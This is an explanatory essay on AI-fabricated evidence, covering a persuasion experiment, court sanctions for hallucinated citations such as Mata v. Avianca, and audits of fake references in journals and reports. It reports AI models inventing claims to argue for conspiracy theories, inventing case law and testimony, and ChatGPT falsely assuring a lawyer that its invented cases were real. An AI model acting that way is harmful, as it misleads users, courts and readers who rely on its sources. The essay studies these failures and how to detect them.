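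A higher rate of false claims did not lead to a larger increase in belief. In a fourth experiment with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points, and 41% of its claims supporting them were false. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 points, and 89% of its claims were false. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories, and belief fell by 14 points.

Although the averages were equal, 16% of people in the first experiment moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Arguments against the theories also had much more effect on what people said they would post on social media.

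Even if a true claim and a false one are equally persuasive, a model that can invent evidence has an advantage, because it never runs out of evidence. The third experiment shows how large this advantage can be. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims, its effect when arguing for the theories fell by about 7 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this largely to conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, but based on their figures, those conversations seem to account for less than half of the drop. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept about 64% of the standard version's effect, or roughly 7.6 points, so around 4 of the 7 points came from weaker arguments.

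Instructing the model to use accurate evidence reduced the effect of arguments for the theories by about a third, even when the model argued for them as instructed. It made no significant difference to arguments against the theories, which were usually right. The remaining effect of the arguments for the theories shows that accurate claims can also mislead if a model selects them carefully or leaves out the context.

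## Fabricated authorities in court

Court filings are among the few documents in which other people routinely check the support for a claim. In countries such as the United States and England, lawyers argue that a judge should follow earlier decisions in similar cases, so their briefs, or written legal arguments, cite those decisions and often quote them. Each citation shows where to find the decision. In "925 F.3d 1339", 925 is the volume, F.3d is the third series of the Federal Reporter (a set of law reports), and 1339 is the decision's first page.

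The opposing side has a good reason to look up each citation, because an argument that relies on a nonexistent case may fail. The judge may look it up too, and the written ruling then records the result. Nobody keeps a comparable record of invented surveys about everyday products such as kettles.

This system can still fail. In *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a California case, a lawyer cited two invented decisions, the other side did not flag them at first, and a court order then cited them. When the other side did object, the lawyer insisted that both were "valid, published precedents" and gave further details about them, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

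### *Mata v. Avianca*, from prompt to sanction

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers responded that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

Steven Schwartz did the research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing because Schwartz could not practise in that court. Their firm's research service gave them limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. Judge Castel's 2023 sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca* reproduces the prompts. In the first, Schwartz told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" ("tolled" means paused).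 ChatGPT's answer reached that conclusion without citing any cases. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. These citations were post-hoc support, since the conclusion was in both Schwartz's prompt and ChatGPT's answer before any case appeared.

LoDuca filed the argument on 1 March 2023 and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true. He had checked the style but had not read any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Castel also searched, could not find several, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. On 25 April, LoDuca submitted copies or excerpts of eight, six of which ChatGPT had written.

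The longest discussion in the order concerns one of the six, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. It begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into a claim by another man whom an airline had refused to board. Its own citations go wrong in several different ways:

| Cited in the fake *Varghese* decision | What Castel found |
|---|---|
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.* | No such case exists, and a different case appears at that citation |
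| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* | A real case has this name, but with a different citation and on a different issue |
| *In re Rimstat* | The case and citation are real, but the decision is about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct, not bankruptcy |
| *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* | The case and citation are real, but the quoted words are not in it |

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and whether the others were fake. It replied that the cases were real and that he could find them in the Westlaw and LexisNexis databases. The same model had written the cases, so its answer was not an independent check.

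It is unclear when he asked ChatGPT about the cases. His affidavit in May suggested that ChatGPT had reassured him before he relied on them in court, but in June he said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions on 4 May, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was fake. Castel counted the changing accounts as evidence of bad faith.

Schwartz had also searched for the full *Varghese* decision. He could not find it, which was evidence that the case was fabricated, but he decided that it might be unpublished or hard to access.

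On 22 June, Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

Even the lawyers defending Schwartz and the firm accidentally included three of the invented cases in their own list of authorities, although they soon noticed and corrected the mistake.

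### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025. His database had 912 entries around late January 2026, 1,455 on 17 May, and 2,184 on 10 October. It had 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Each entry is therefore a decision, which may involve several false citations and does not necessarily include a sanction. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the October version and found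 that only 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction.

The main categories are *fabricated* (the source does not exist), *false quotes* (the source does not contain the quoted words) and *misrepresented* (the source does not support the filing's claim about it). Another category covers outdated law, such as a decision that a higher court has overturned. An entry can belong to several categories. The entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

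Of the 50 most recent entries in the January copy of the database, 47 included fabricated case law, 17 a misrepresented source and 10 a false quotation. Invented cases may be easier to catch than misdescribed real ones, so these counts don't show that lawyers cite invented cases more often.

The database has little information about which AI tools cause the problem. In 44 of those 50 entries, the court had only implied that someone used AI. In *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, a lawyer admitted that two of her citations were fictitious but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that a different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, still listed the case as an AI incident.

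### Why the count is not a rate

To say how often lawyers file invented authorities, a researcher would need this figure:

rate = filings with a hallucinated authority ÷ all filings checked

The database contains neither number. It omits false citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them, and no one records how many filings AI helped to write. A court that checks every citation will also produce more entries than a court that checks none, even if the lawyers in both are equally careless.

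The country totals have the same problem. About two-thirds of the October entries came from the United States, but Charlotin says that American court records are easier to obtain. Counts for Britain vary with what they include. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) bases its count on published judgments from one year. The barrister Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases.

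Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

Some of the decline may be due to a delay in finding decisions. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and late November, but by then it listed only 117 decisions from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were from earlier quarters. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions, and the 19% drop from the first quarter to the third could shrink.

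### Invented testimony in a murder appeal

Most of these cases involve invented law, but in *State v. Sandoval* ChatGPT invented evidence. Stephen Aarons represented Oscar Sandoval, who was appealing a murder conviction in New Mexico. Scarcella (2026) reports in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* that Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary".

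The brief included testimony from four people who were not witnesses, one of them a supposed police officer named Michelle Amarillo. It also attributed false testimony to three real people, including a claim that Sandoval had threatened one of them. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) quotes the court's order, which says the brief also misrepresented two real decisions.

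A legal database could have helped to check the two decisions, but someone had to compare the brief with the trial record to discover that Officer Amarillo did not exist.

In September 2026, the court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the state's disciplinary board. It threw out all the briefs and appointed a public defender, so Sandoval's appeal had to start again. Aarons admitted that he had not told his client about the false statements or the contempt proceedings.

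### A specialist tool and a search engine

Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer in Kentucky, was appealing a client's sentence for drug offences. He used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, to draft his opening brief and then his reply. Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* reports that one clue was the phrase "CoCounsel Skills" in the opening brief's file name.

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit dealt only with Howe's conduct and left the appeal undecided. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026), the judges removed him from the case and denied him payment for his work on it. Howe said he had never used CoCounsel for an appeal brief before. The judges warned that errors remain a risk even when a trusted legal company supplies the tool.

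A lawyer may cite a case invented by AI without setting out to use AI. A British crown prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, cited an invented precedent to the High Court. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". Looking up the case would have prevented this error, but a rule against using chatbots for research might not have.

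### The duty to verify

Under Rule 11, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are based on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves. It also covers anyone who keeps defending a filing after learning that it is wrong.

Courts generally object to lawyers' failure to check citations rather than to their use of AI. The Nebraska court removed the two fictitious citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline, without deciding whether she had used AI. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes another case in which a federal judge fined a lawyer $3,000 and said her real failure was in "delegation, diligence, and response".

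An invented citation does not automatically lead to a sanction. When a judge raises the issue, as Castel did, the appeals court above him requires *subjective bad faith*, which can mean knowingly making a false statement or deliberately avoiding the truth. When the opposing side asks for Rule 11 sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the filing. After that, unreasonable conduct is enough for a sanction.

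Castel found that Schwartz acted in bad faith because he had strong reason to think that two of the cases did not exist and avoided confirming it. Castel wrote that sloppy research alone would merely have been unreasonable. He found that LoDuca acted in bad faith by making no inquiry at all.

Charlotin records a contrasting case, *Gharavi v. Google*, in which a lawyer cited a non-existent case that came from Bloomberg Law, another research service. The judge denied a request for sanctions because the lawyer had not been reckless or dishonest.

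### Candour after discovery

Judges often write that an honest response would have reduced the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said the penalty might have been lighter if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they corrected the filing.

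The amounts alone do not show this clearly. The fine in *Fletcher* was below the $3,000 median that Vaquill AI found for US entries involving lawyers and a dollar amount. Those amounts also mix fines with the other side's legal fees, and some filings contained far more false citations than others.

A correction can itself be misleading. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers in Oregon deleted invented cases from a filing but kept the statements of law they had supposedly supported. The judge called this a coverup. The deletion removed the visible error but left those statements without any support. The amount in this case, $110,204.38, was the largest among the US lawyer entries.

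Courts also consider whether someone is likely to repeat the mistake. Castel kept the penalty low partly because the lawyers had no disciplinary record and he thought they were unlikely to do it again. But repetition doesn't always bring a heavy penalty. Two entries in the January copy, both for people without lawyers, are numbered 2 and appear to be second incidents in the same dispute. One led the court to strike the filings, while the other led only to a warning.

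### People without lawyers

Of the 1,492 US entries in the October database, 885 involve people who represent themselves and 587 involve lawyers. People who represent themselves have the same duty as lawyers to check their sources, but they usually lack legal training and may not have access to a paid research service.

Courts seem to treat self-represented people more leniently than lawyers. Of the 50 entries in the January copy, 28 were for self-represented people, and 16 of those resulted in a warning. Only five of the 21 entries for lawyers did. Lawyers more often faced orders to explain themselves, referrals to a professional body or other measures. These numbers are small, and the two groups may have made different kinds of errors.

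Courts are not always lenient. One of the 28 cases ended in a recommendation to dismiss the claim permanently, and in another the judge imposed a $500 penalty.

A lawyer's false citations can also harm the client. Buckley (2026), in *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*, reports that the court dismissed one petition and struck a response in another case. A fine punishes the person who failed to check the citations, but a dismissal can make a party lose the case. If a court removes only the false citations, the other side may still have paid its lawyers to expose them.

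### Rules that require a certificate

Some judges want people to confirm in advance that they have checked any AI-generated material. Government Technology reports that one New Mexico judge issued his own order for lawyers and self-represented people who rely on generative AI. KANW (2026), a public radio station, reports that other judges in the state are drafting separate guidelines for lawyers, self-represented people and court staff.

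Appeals courts have been more cautious. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring an AI certificate for every filing but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit imposed a certification requirement in *Lnu*, but only on the sanctioned firm and only for two years.

One argument against a general certificate is that every signature already carries a similar promise under Rule 11. LoDuca went further and swore that his filing was true without reading any of the cases it cited, so another signature might not have changed his behaviour. A certificate that applies only to people who knowingly used AI would also not cover an invented case copied from a search page or a colleague's draft.

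The argument in favour is strongest for people who don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. A form that tells them to open every decision they cite could prevent an honest mistake, which a fine after the hearing cannot do. The form would probably work better if it asked for a link to each decision or a copy, because a person can tick a box without checking anything.

Courts can also investigate after a problem appears. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit ordered lawyers to explain who wrote their briefs, whether they had used AI, and how they had checked the citations. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* reports that the judges rejected the objection that these questions intruded on confidential lawyer-client communications.

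### Whether sanctions deter

Castel chose $5,000 as "sufficient but not more than necessary" to discourage the lawyers and others from doing the same. The case attracted wide publicity, but the number of US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025. There were already 361 for 2026 by October.

Publicity either did not reach some people or did not change what they did. At the hearing in the New Mexico murder appeal, Justice C. Shannon Bacon told Aarons lawyers' reliance on hallucinations was "an above-the-fold story every single day". Aarons said he had not understood how far AI could invent facts. A larger fine is unlikely to deter someone who doesn't think the risk applies to them.

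However, the rising count doesn't prove that sanctions fail, because far more lawyers now use AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates, mostly students, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Courts and opponents have also learned to look for invented cases. And the database records only people whom the threat of sanctions didn't stop, so it leaves out lawyers who started checking their citations because of *Mata*.

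The decline in 2026 is equally ambiguous. Sanctions may have made lawyers more careful, but better tools, which is Charlotin's explanation, would produce the same pattern. If better tools are the main reason, the remaining errors may become harder to spot. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models cited real cases but sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or gave up points that their client did not need to concede.

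Courts seem to disagree about how severely to punish invented citations. The law firm Kegler Brown compares *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, which the Seventh Circuit decided four days earlier, and concludes that judges agree on the duty to verify but not on the punishment. Researchers could use such differences to test whether strict penalties deter, by checking random samples of filings from strict and lenient courts before and after the penalties changed. Lawyers in both have access to the same improving tools, so if strictness deters, invented citations should fall faster in the strict courts.

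## Fabricated references in journals and official reports

Journal articles have no opposing side to check their citations. Peer reviewers mostly judge the methods and the argument, so a reference to a paper that doesn't exist can stay in print for years. Two large audits in 2026 both found that such references rose steeply from mid-2024, but the rates they reported for the same archive differ by a factor of almost 20.

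### A comparison with the years before ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references whose titles matched no known work, and how far it had risen since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Before then the share was small and fairly steady, and the unmatched titles came from ordinary problems such as badly formatted references and works that databases don't list. They attribute the increase since then to language models, but they did not try to prove that any particular reference was fabricated.

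The references came from four collections. Three of them, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, mainly host preprints, which are papers posted before journal review. The fourth, PubMed Central (PMC), archives published biomedical papers, and Zhao and colleagues used a random 10% of its recent ones.

A program searched for each title in two large indexes of research, allowing for small differences in spelling, and found 95.1% of them. GPT-4o-mini then removed references to non-academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, the program searched Google Scholar and accepted a title if it found the paper itself or at least three mentions of it, according to the *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues.

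By August 2025, the estimated share of fabricated references was 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PMC, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science and law. The total of 146,932 fabricated references for 2025 includes figures for the last four months projected from earlier growth.

To check the statistical estimates, eight students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. The share that didn't exist agreed, within the margin of error, with the estimate for every collection.

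Most affected papers contain only a few false references. In PMC, the share of papers in which some, but no more than 10%, of the references were unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.018 points.

### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators decide whether a submission is suitable for the site, often from its title and abstract. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references get past them. The rate of such references was 4.5 times as high in rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones. If both figures describe the same submissions, the rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all references but 21% of the nonexistent ones. Moderation therefore catches some fabrication, even though its purpose is different.

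To see how often journals catch fabricated references, Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained after publication. The estimate covers only papers that journals accepted, so it leaves out any that editors rejected because of their references.

For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) interviewed Alison Johnston, a political scientist and journal co-editor who had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January because of fake references. A company that screens references for publishers told Naddaf and Quill that it flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published work.

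### A search for individual fabrications

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for fabricated references in 2.47 million PMC papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. The papers contained 125.6 million references, and they checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number the PubMed database gives each article it lists.

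1. A program fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference.
2. Automatic rules discarded mismatches that came from faulty extraction.
3. Claude 3.5 Haiku discarded mismatches that looked like ordinary errors, such as a shortened title.
4. The program searched four databases, including Google Scholar, for the remaining references and classed those it found in none of them as fabricated.

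This process found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that 246 papers had three or more. The most extreme example was a paper on urinary surgery, in which 18 of 30 checked references were fabricated.

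Three reviewers examined 500 of the program's results and found that 91% of the references it had flagged as fabricated were in fact fabricated. They did not measure how many fabricated references the program had missed.

### Why the rates differ

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PMC gained 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years of papers from the same archive.

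The published rates use different units. Zhao and colleagues give a percentage of references, while Topaz and colleagues give the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which reached 56.9 in early 2026. Their papers had an average of 39.3 references with a PubMed identifier (97.1 million ÷ 2.47 million), so the percentage is:

56.9 ÷ (10,000 × 39.3) = 0.0145%

Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% is about 19 times as high, although it describes an earlier month. With the other audit's figure for the last quarter of 2025, 51.3 per 10,000 papers, the ratio is about 21.

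| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | Academic references with a title | References with a PubMed identifier |
| What they count | Unmatched titles above the November 2022 level | Individual references that fail every check |
| A real paper with a heavily reworded title | May count | Counts as an error, not a fabrication |
| Latest period | August 2025 | 1 January to 18 February 2026 |
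| Share of references in PMC | 0.27% | About 0.0145% |

The choice of references probably matters most. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter the *Lancet* audit only if it carried an invented number or one that belonged to another paper. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that publishers' or PMC's software attached many of these identifiers by matching false references to real articles. Any fabricated references the software couldn't match would have no identifier, so the audit would have skipped them.

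The excluded references made up 23% of the total. If they account for the whole gap, the fabricated share among them would be:

(0.27% − 0.77 × 0.0145%) ÷ 0.23 = 1.1%

This is about one fabricated reference for every eight papers, which seems possible. But Topaz and colleagues say the excluded references are mostly to websites, books and reports. Zhao and colleagues left out many of those too, so the rate among the excluded academic references would have to be higher than 1.1%.

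The filters also lower the count in the *Lancet* audit, because each one can discard real fabrications along with false alarms. Google Scholar sometimes lists works found only in other papers' reference lists, so a fabricated reference may have passed the last check because Google Scholar had already indexed it from such a list.

The estimate from Zhao and colleagues could be too high. Subtracting the 2022 level removes ordinary matching errors only if their rate stays constant, and *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found that extraction errors can look like fabrications. Databases may also have been slower to list the newest papers, which would make real references in recent work harder to match. The students' searches make a large error of this kind unlikely, but with 100 references per collection, the fabricated share has a margin of error of around ten percentage points.

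A separate estimate supports the higher rate. Naddaf and Quill describe an analysis in which a company's AI tool ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked. *Nature*'s journalists checked the top 100 by hand and found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. That is 1.6% of the sample, and it may be too low because nobody checked the rest by hand. It is much closer to the 1.43-point rise that Zhao and colleagues found among lightly affected PMC papers than to the *Lancet* audit's 2025 figure of one paper in 458, or 0.2%. However, *Nature*'s sample also included books and other subjects.

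The *Lancet* audit therefore probably misses most fabricated references in PMC. It is still better evidence that a particular paper contains fabricated references, because Zhao and colleagues only estimate how many of their unmatched references are fabricated, without identifying which ones.

### Who cites them and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues compared papers that had unmatched references with others from the same month and field. They estimate that, before 2023, last authors on papers with fabricated references had published fewer papers than last authors on the comparison papers: 62% fewer in arXiv, 73% fewer in SSRN and 27% fewer in PMC. By 2025 the two groups were publishing about as much as each other. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of fabricated references.

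Inexperienced researchers may be less likely to notice that a cited work is unfamiliar, and a small team has fewer people to check the reference list. But experienced researchers can also miss false references. Maxim Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he started the audit after a chatbot added a false reference to his own commentary. He studies AI and had checked every citation, but the journal's editor was the one who questioned the reference.

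Authors named in fabricated references were 22% less likely than those in real references to match an existing researcher. Those who did match tended to be well known already, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors in comparable real references. They were also somewhat more likely to have male names. This fits how models assemble references, since they are likely to choose names that appear often in the training data.

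The real references in the affected papers also favoured prominent authors, though the evidence for this is weaker. If models suggested many of these real references, the effect on who gets cited could be much larger than that of the fabricated references alone.

Fabricated references can credit real researchers, who may not welcome it. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from a Google Scholar alert that a dentistry paper had cited him. The cited title resembled one of his preprints, but the reference said it had appeared in *Nature*. A co-author of the dentistry paper told Naddaf and Quill that a language model had suggested the reference, and the journal corrected it. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to the scholar Sarah Richardson about a hallucinated citation involving her work.

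### Language models, paper mills and ordinary error

The strongest evidence that language models cause fabricated references comes from authors' own accounts of what they did. In July 2026, the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain after its editors noticed references they couldn't verify. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the commentary's authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed identifiers and asked it to turn them into formatted references. Most of the references did not exist. A researcher can therefore end up with fabricated references without asking a model to find sources.

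Such admissions cover only a few papers. Zhao and colleagues studied the literature as a whole, comparing fabrication rates with a program's estimates of how much AI-written text the abstracts contained. Subfields of arXiv with more AI-written text had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern held for individual papers. This doesn't prove that AI produced the references, because a careless author might both use AI for the abstract and copy references without checking them.

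The timing also fits, but imperfectly. Topaz and colleagues say that the effect should appear from mid-2024, because models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023 and papers take 100 to 200 days to publish. But 200 days after late 2022 is mid-2023. Fabricated references in arXiv papers also rose most steeply from mid-2024, although preprints don't have to wait for a journal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise lagged behind the models' release because AI research assistants that generate citations automatically came later.

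*Paper mills*, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality papers, are another possible cause. Topaz and colleagues found 11 papers in one surgical journal with the same two core authors and 15 fabricated references in total on unrelated subjects. However, 91% of the affected papers in their audit had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of these were probably honest mistakes by authors who used AI. Paper mills can use language models too, so a mill's fabricated references may still have come from a model.

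Papers also cited nonexistent references before chatbots. People can create such a reference by merging two similar papers or misremembering a title. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay (2025) examined one with 43 citations on Google Scholar, some in papers dated 2019 and 2021. However, the citing papers were of such poor quality that their dates may be wrong.

Ordinary error can explain the low rate in 2023, but it is unlikely to explain a twelvefold increase in two years. Language models probably caused most of the rise, through their use by both careless authors and paper mills. Neither audit can show how much each group contributed.

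### Reports for governments and companies

Government and consultancy reports usually don't go through peer review, and nobody has audited a large sample of them, so the known cases of fabricated references come from reports that someone chose to check.

In August 2025, the consultancy Deloitte delivered an A$439,000 report to an Australian government department. According to *Why do AI models hallucinate*, from the newsletter dustincoledata, the report attributed invented quotations to a real judge, mentioned another judge who did not exist and cited nonexistent academic papers. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a separate Deloitte report, on a Canadian province's shortage of nurses and doctors, which cited fake studies under real researchers' names.

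KPMG published a report on AI agents in October 2025 and withdrew it in June 2026 after several organisations disputed its claims about their use of AI, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). The detection company GPTZero had analysed the report's 45 citations, and only five checked out, according to the same newsletter. *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026) describes a mixture of fabricated and mangled citations, so some of the other 40 may point to real sources. The bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service could recognise false claims about themselves without checking the references, but most invented studies don't make claims about an organisation that could spot the error this way.

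False citations can also affect policy. *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), from the small news site Crosscheck, reports that a federal judge found that the US health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. According to the article, they appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none was available. If so, the legal duty to give evidence created a need that invented citations could meet, as a user's request for sources does.

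### How a false reference spreads

Newer models may add fewer false references. Queen and Zou (2026) found in *The shelf life of LLM findings* that recent models rarely fabricate citations, even when given the prompts for which 55% of the citations were fake in 2023. But the false references already in print remain and can spread.

A researcher may copy a fabricated reference from another paper's reference list. Tay cites a 2003 study estimating that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read the original. Google Scholar can make the fabricated reference look more credible. When it finds a reference that matches no document, it may create an entry marked "[CITATION]", with a title and a citation count. Real works that aren't online get the same kind of entry, so readers can't easily tell a fabricated work from a real one.

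Chatbots that search the web can make a similar mistake. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the nonexistent paper with 43 citations. It answered confidently that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited it. A paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake, but its answers changed with the wording of the prompt. Searching the web doesn't help if the model treats a mention of a paper as proof that the paper exists.

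Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that they could not link to any real publication. This shows that false references are entering the index. It does not show how often people copy them, because the count includes entries mentioned only once, possibly in the paper that introduced the reference.

Zhao and colleagues warn that future models could also learn false references from their training data. Tay doubts this because each false reference appears rarely. Niimi's results with GPT-4.1 support Tay's view, since the model began to recall particular papers only when they had around 90 citations. Few invented papers will reach that number, although the most common ones might.

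Even if nobody copies the false reference, other researchers may rely on the paper that contains it. Review articles are a particular concern because medical guidelines draw on them. They had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the *Lancet* audit, compared with 10.6 for other papers. But reviews also cite more works, so each reference may be no less reliable. The University of Eastern Finland, which employs one of the audit's authors, said in its announcement *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* that false references have already reached systematic reviews that inform medical care.

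Corrections could slow the spread, but publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz and colleagues did their audit. In November 2025, a paper in one journal cited a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to a Retraction Watch cofounder. The journal had still not updated the paper a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

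Editors and researchers also disagree about what publishers should do. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, want them to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly to make authors check more carefully. Topaz wants journals to retract only papers whose conclusions depend on the false references, and to correct the rest. His approach seems fairer when a formatting tool has garbled one minor citation. But it requires someone to work out what each reference was supporting, which takes much longer than finding that the reference doesn't exist.

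## Checking citations and numbers

Looking up a reference is usually the quickest way to expose false support, but a real reference can still mislead. Other checks go further, though none is conclusive.

| Check | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the reference | The source exists | It may not back the claim |
| Read the source | It says what the answer claims | The source may be mistaken |
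| Test the arithmetic | The number is possible | Invented numbers can be possible too |
| Trace the number to the data | It matches a record | The record may describe something else, or come from a flawed experiment |

### An audit that withdrew its result

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University in Turkey reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. A reader's question led him to recheck the figure, and he withdrew it in November. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, puts the share of fabricated references at 0.14%.

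His first program read the references from PDF files. When a PDF lost the space between a DOI and the next words, the program treated the whole string as one DOI, which didn't work. It also seems to have mistaken pieces of tables and captions for references, and it found no references in 16 of the 50 papers.

For the new audit, İlter took the references from the papers' source files. A program confirmed 8,645 of the 9,012 scholarly references it could check. He then reviewed 326 doubtful entries with help from Claude and classified 13 as fabricated. None of those 13 was among the 939 citations listed as phantoms in the first version, and 652 of those 939 led to the cited work.

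Nine of the 13 mix parts of real publications with invented details. One cites a real paper on Self-Refine, a method in which a model revises its own answers. It gives the correct identifier but invented authors, and it adds "with GPT-4" to the title. The link leads to a real paper on the right subject, so readers have to compare the authors and title to notice the problem.

The new rate is much more believable than the old one, but its 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25% is too narrow because it treats the references as independent, when 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers. Another 50 papers could easily give a different rate, so the result doesn't clearly conflict with Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 0.39% for arXiv. Also, no second person independently checked İlter's verdicts.

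### When most flags are wrong

If fabrication is rare, most of the references that even a good detector flags can be real. Suppose a publisher checks 100,000 references, of which 0.3% are fabricated. Its detector catches 95% of the fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. It would therefore flag 285 fabricated references and 997 real ones.

| | References | Flagged | Not flagged |
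|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| Real | 99,700 | 997 | 98,703 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,282 | 98,718 |

Only 285 of the 1,282 flags, or about 22%, are right. A publisher that treated every flag as proof would accuse writers of fabricating 997 real references. For 90% of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about three in every 10,000 real references.

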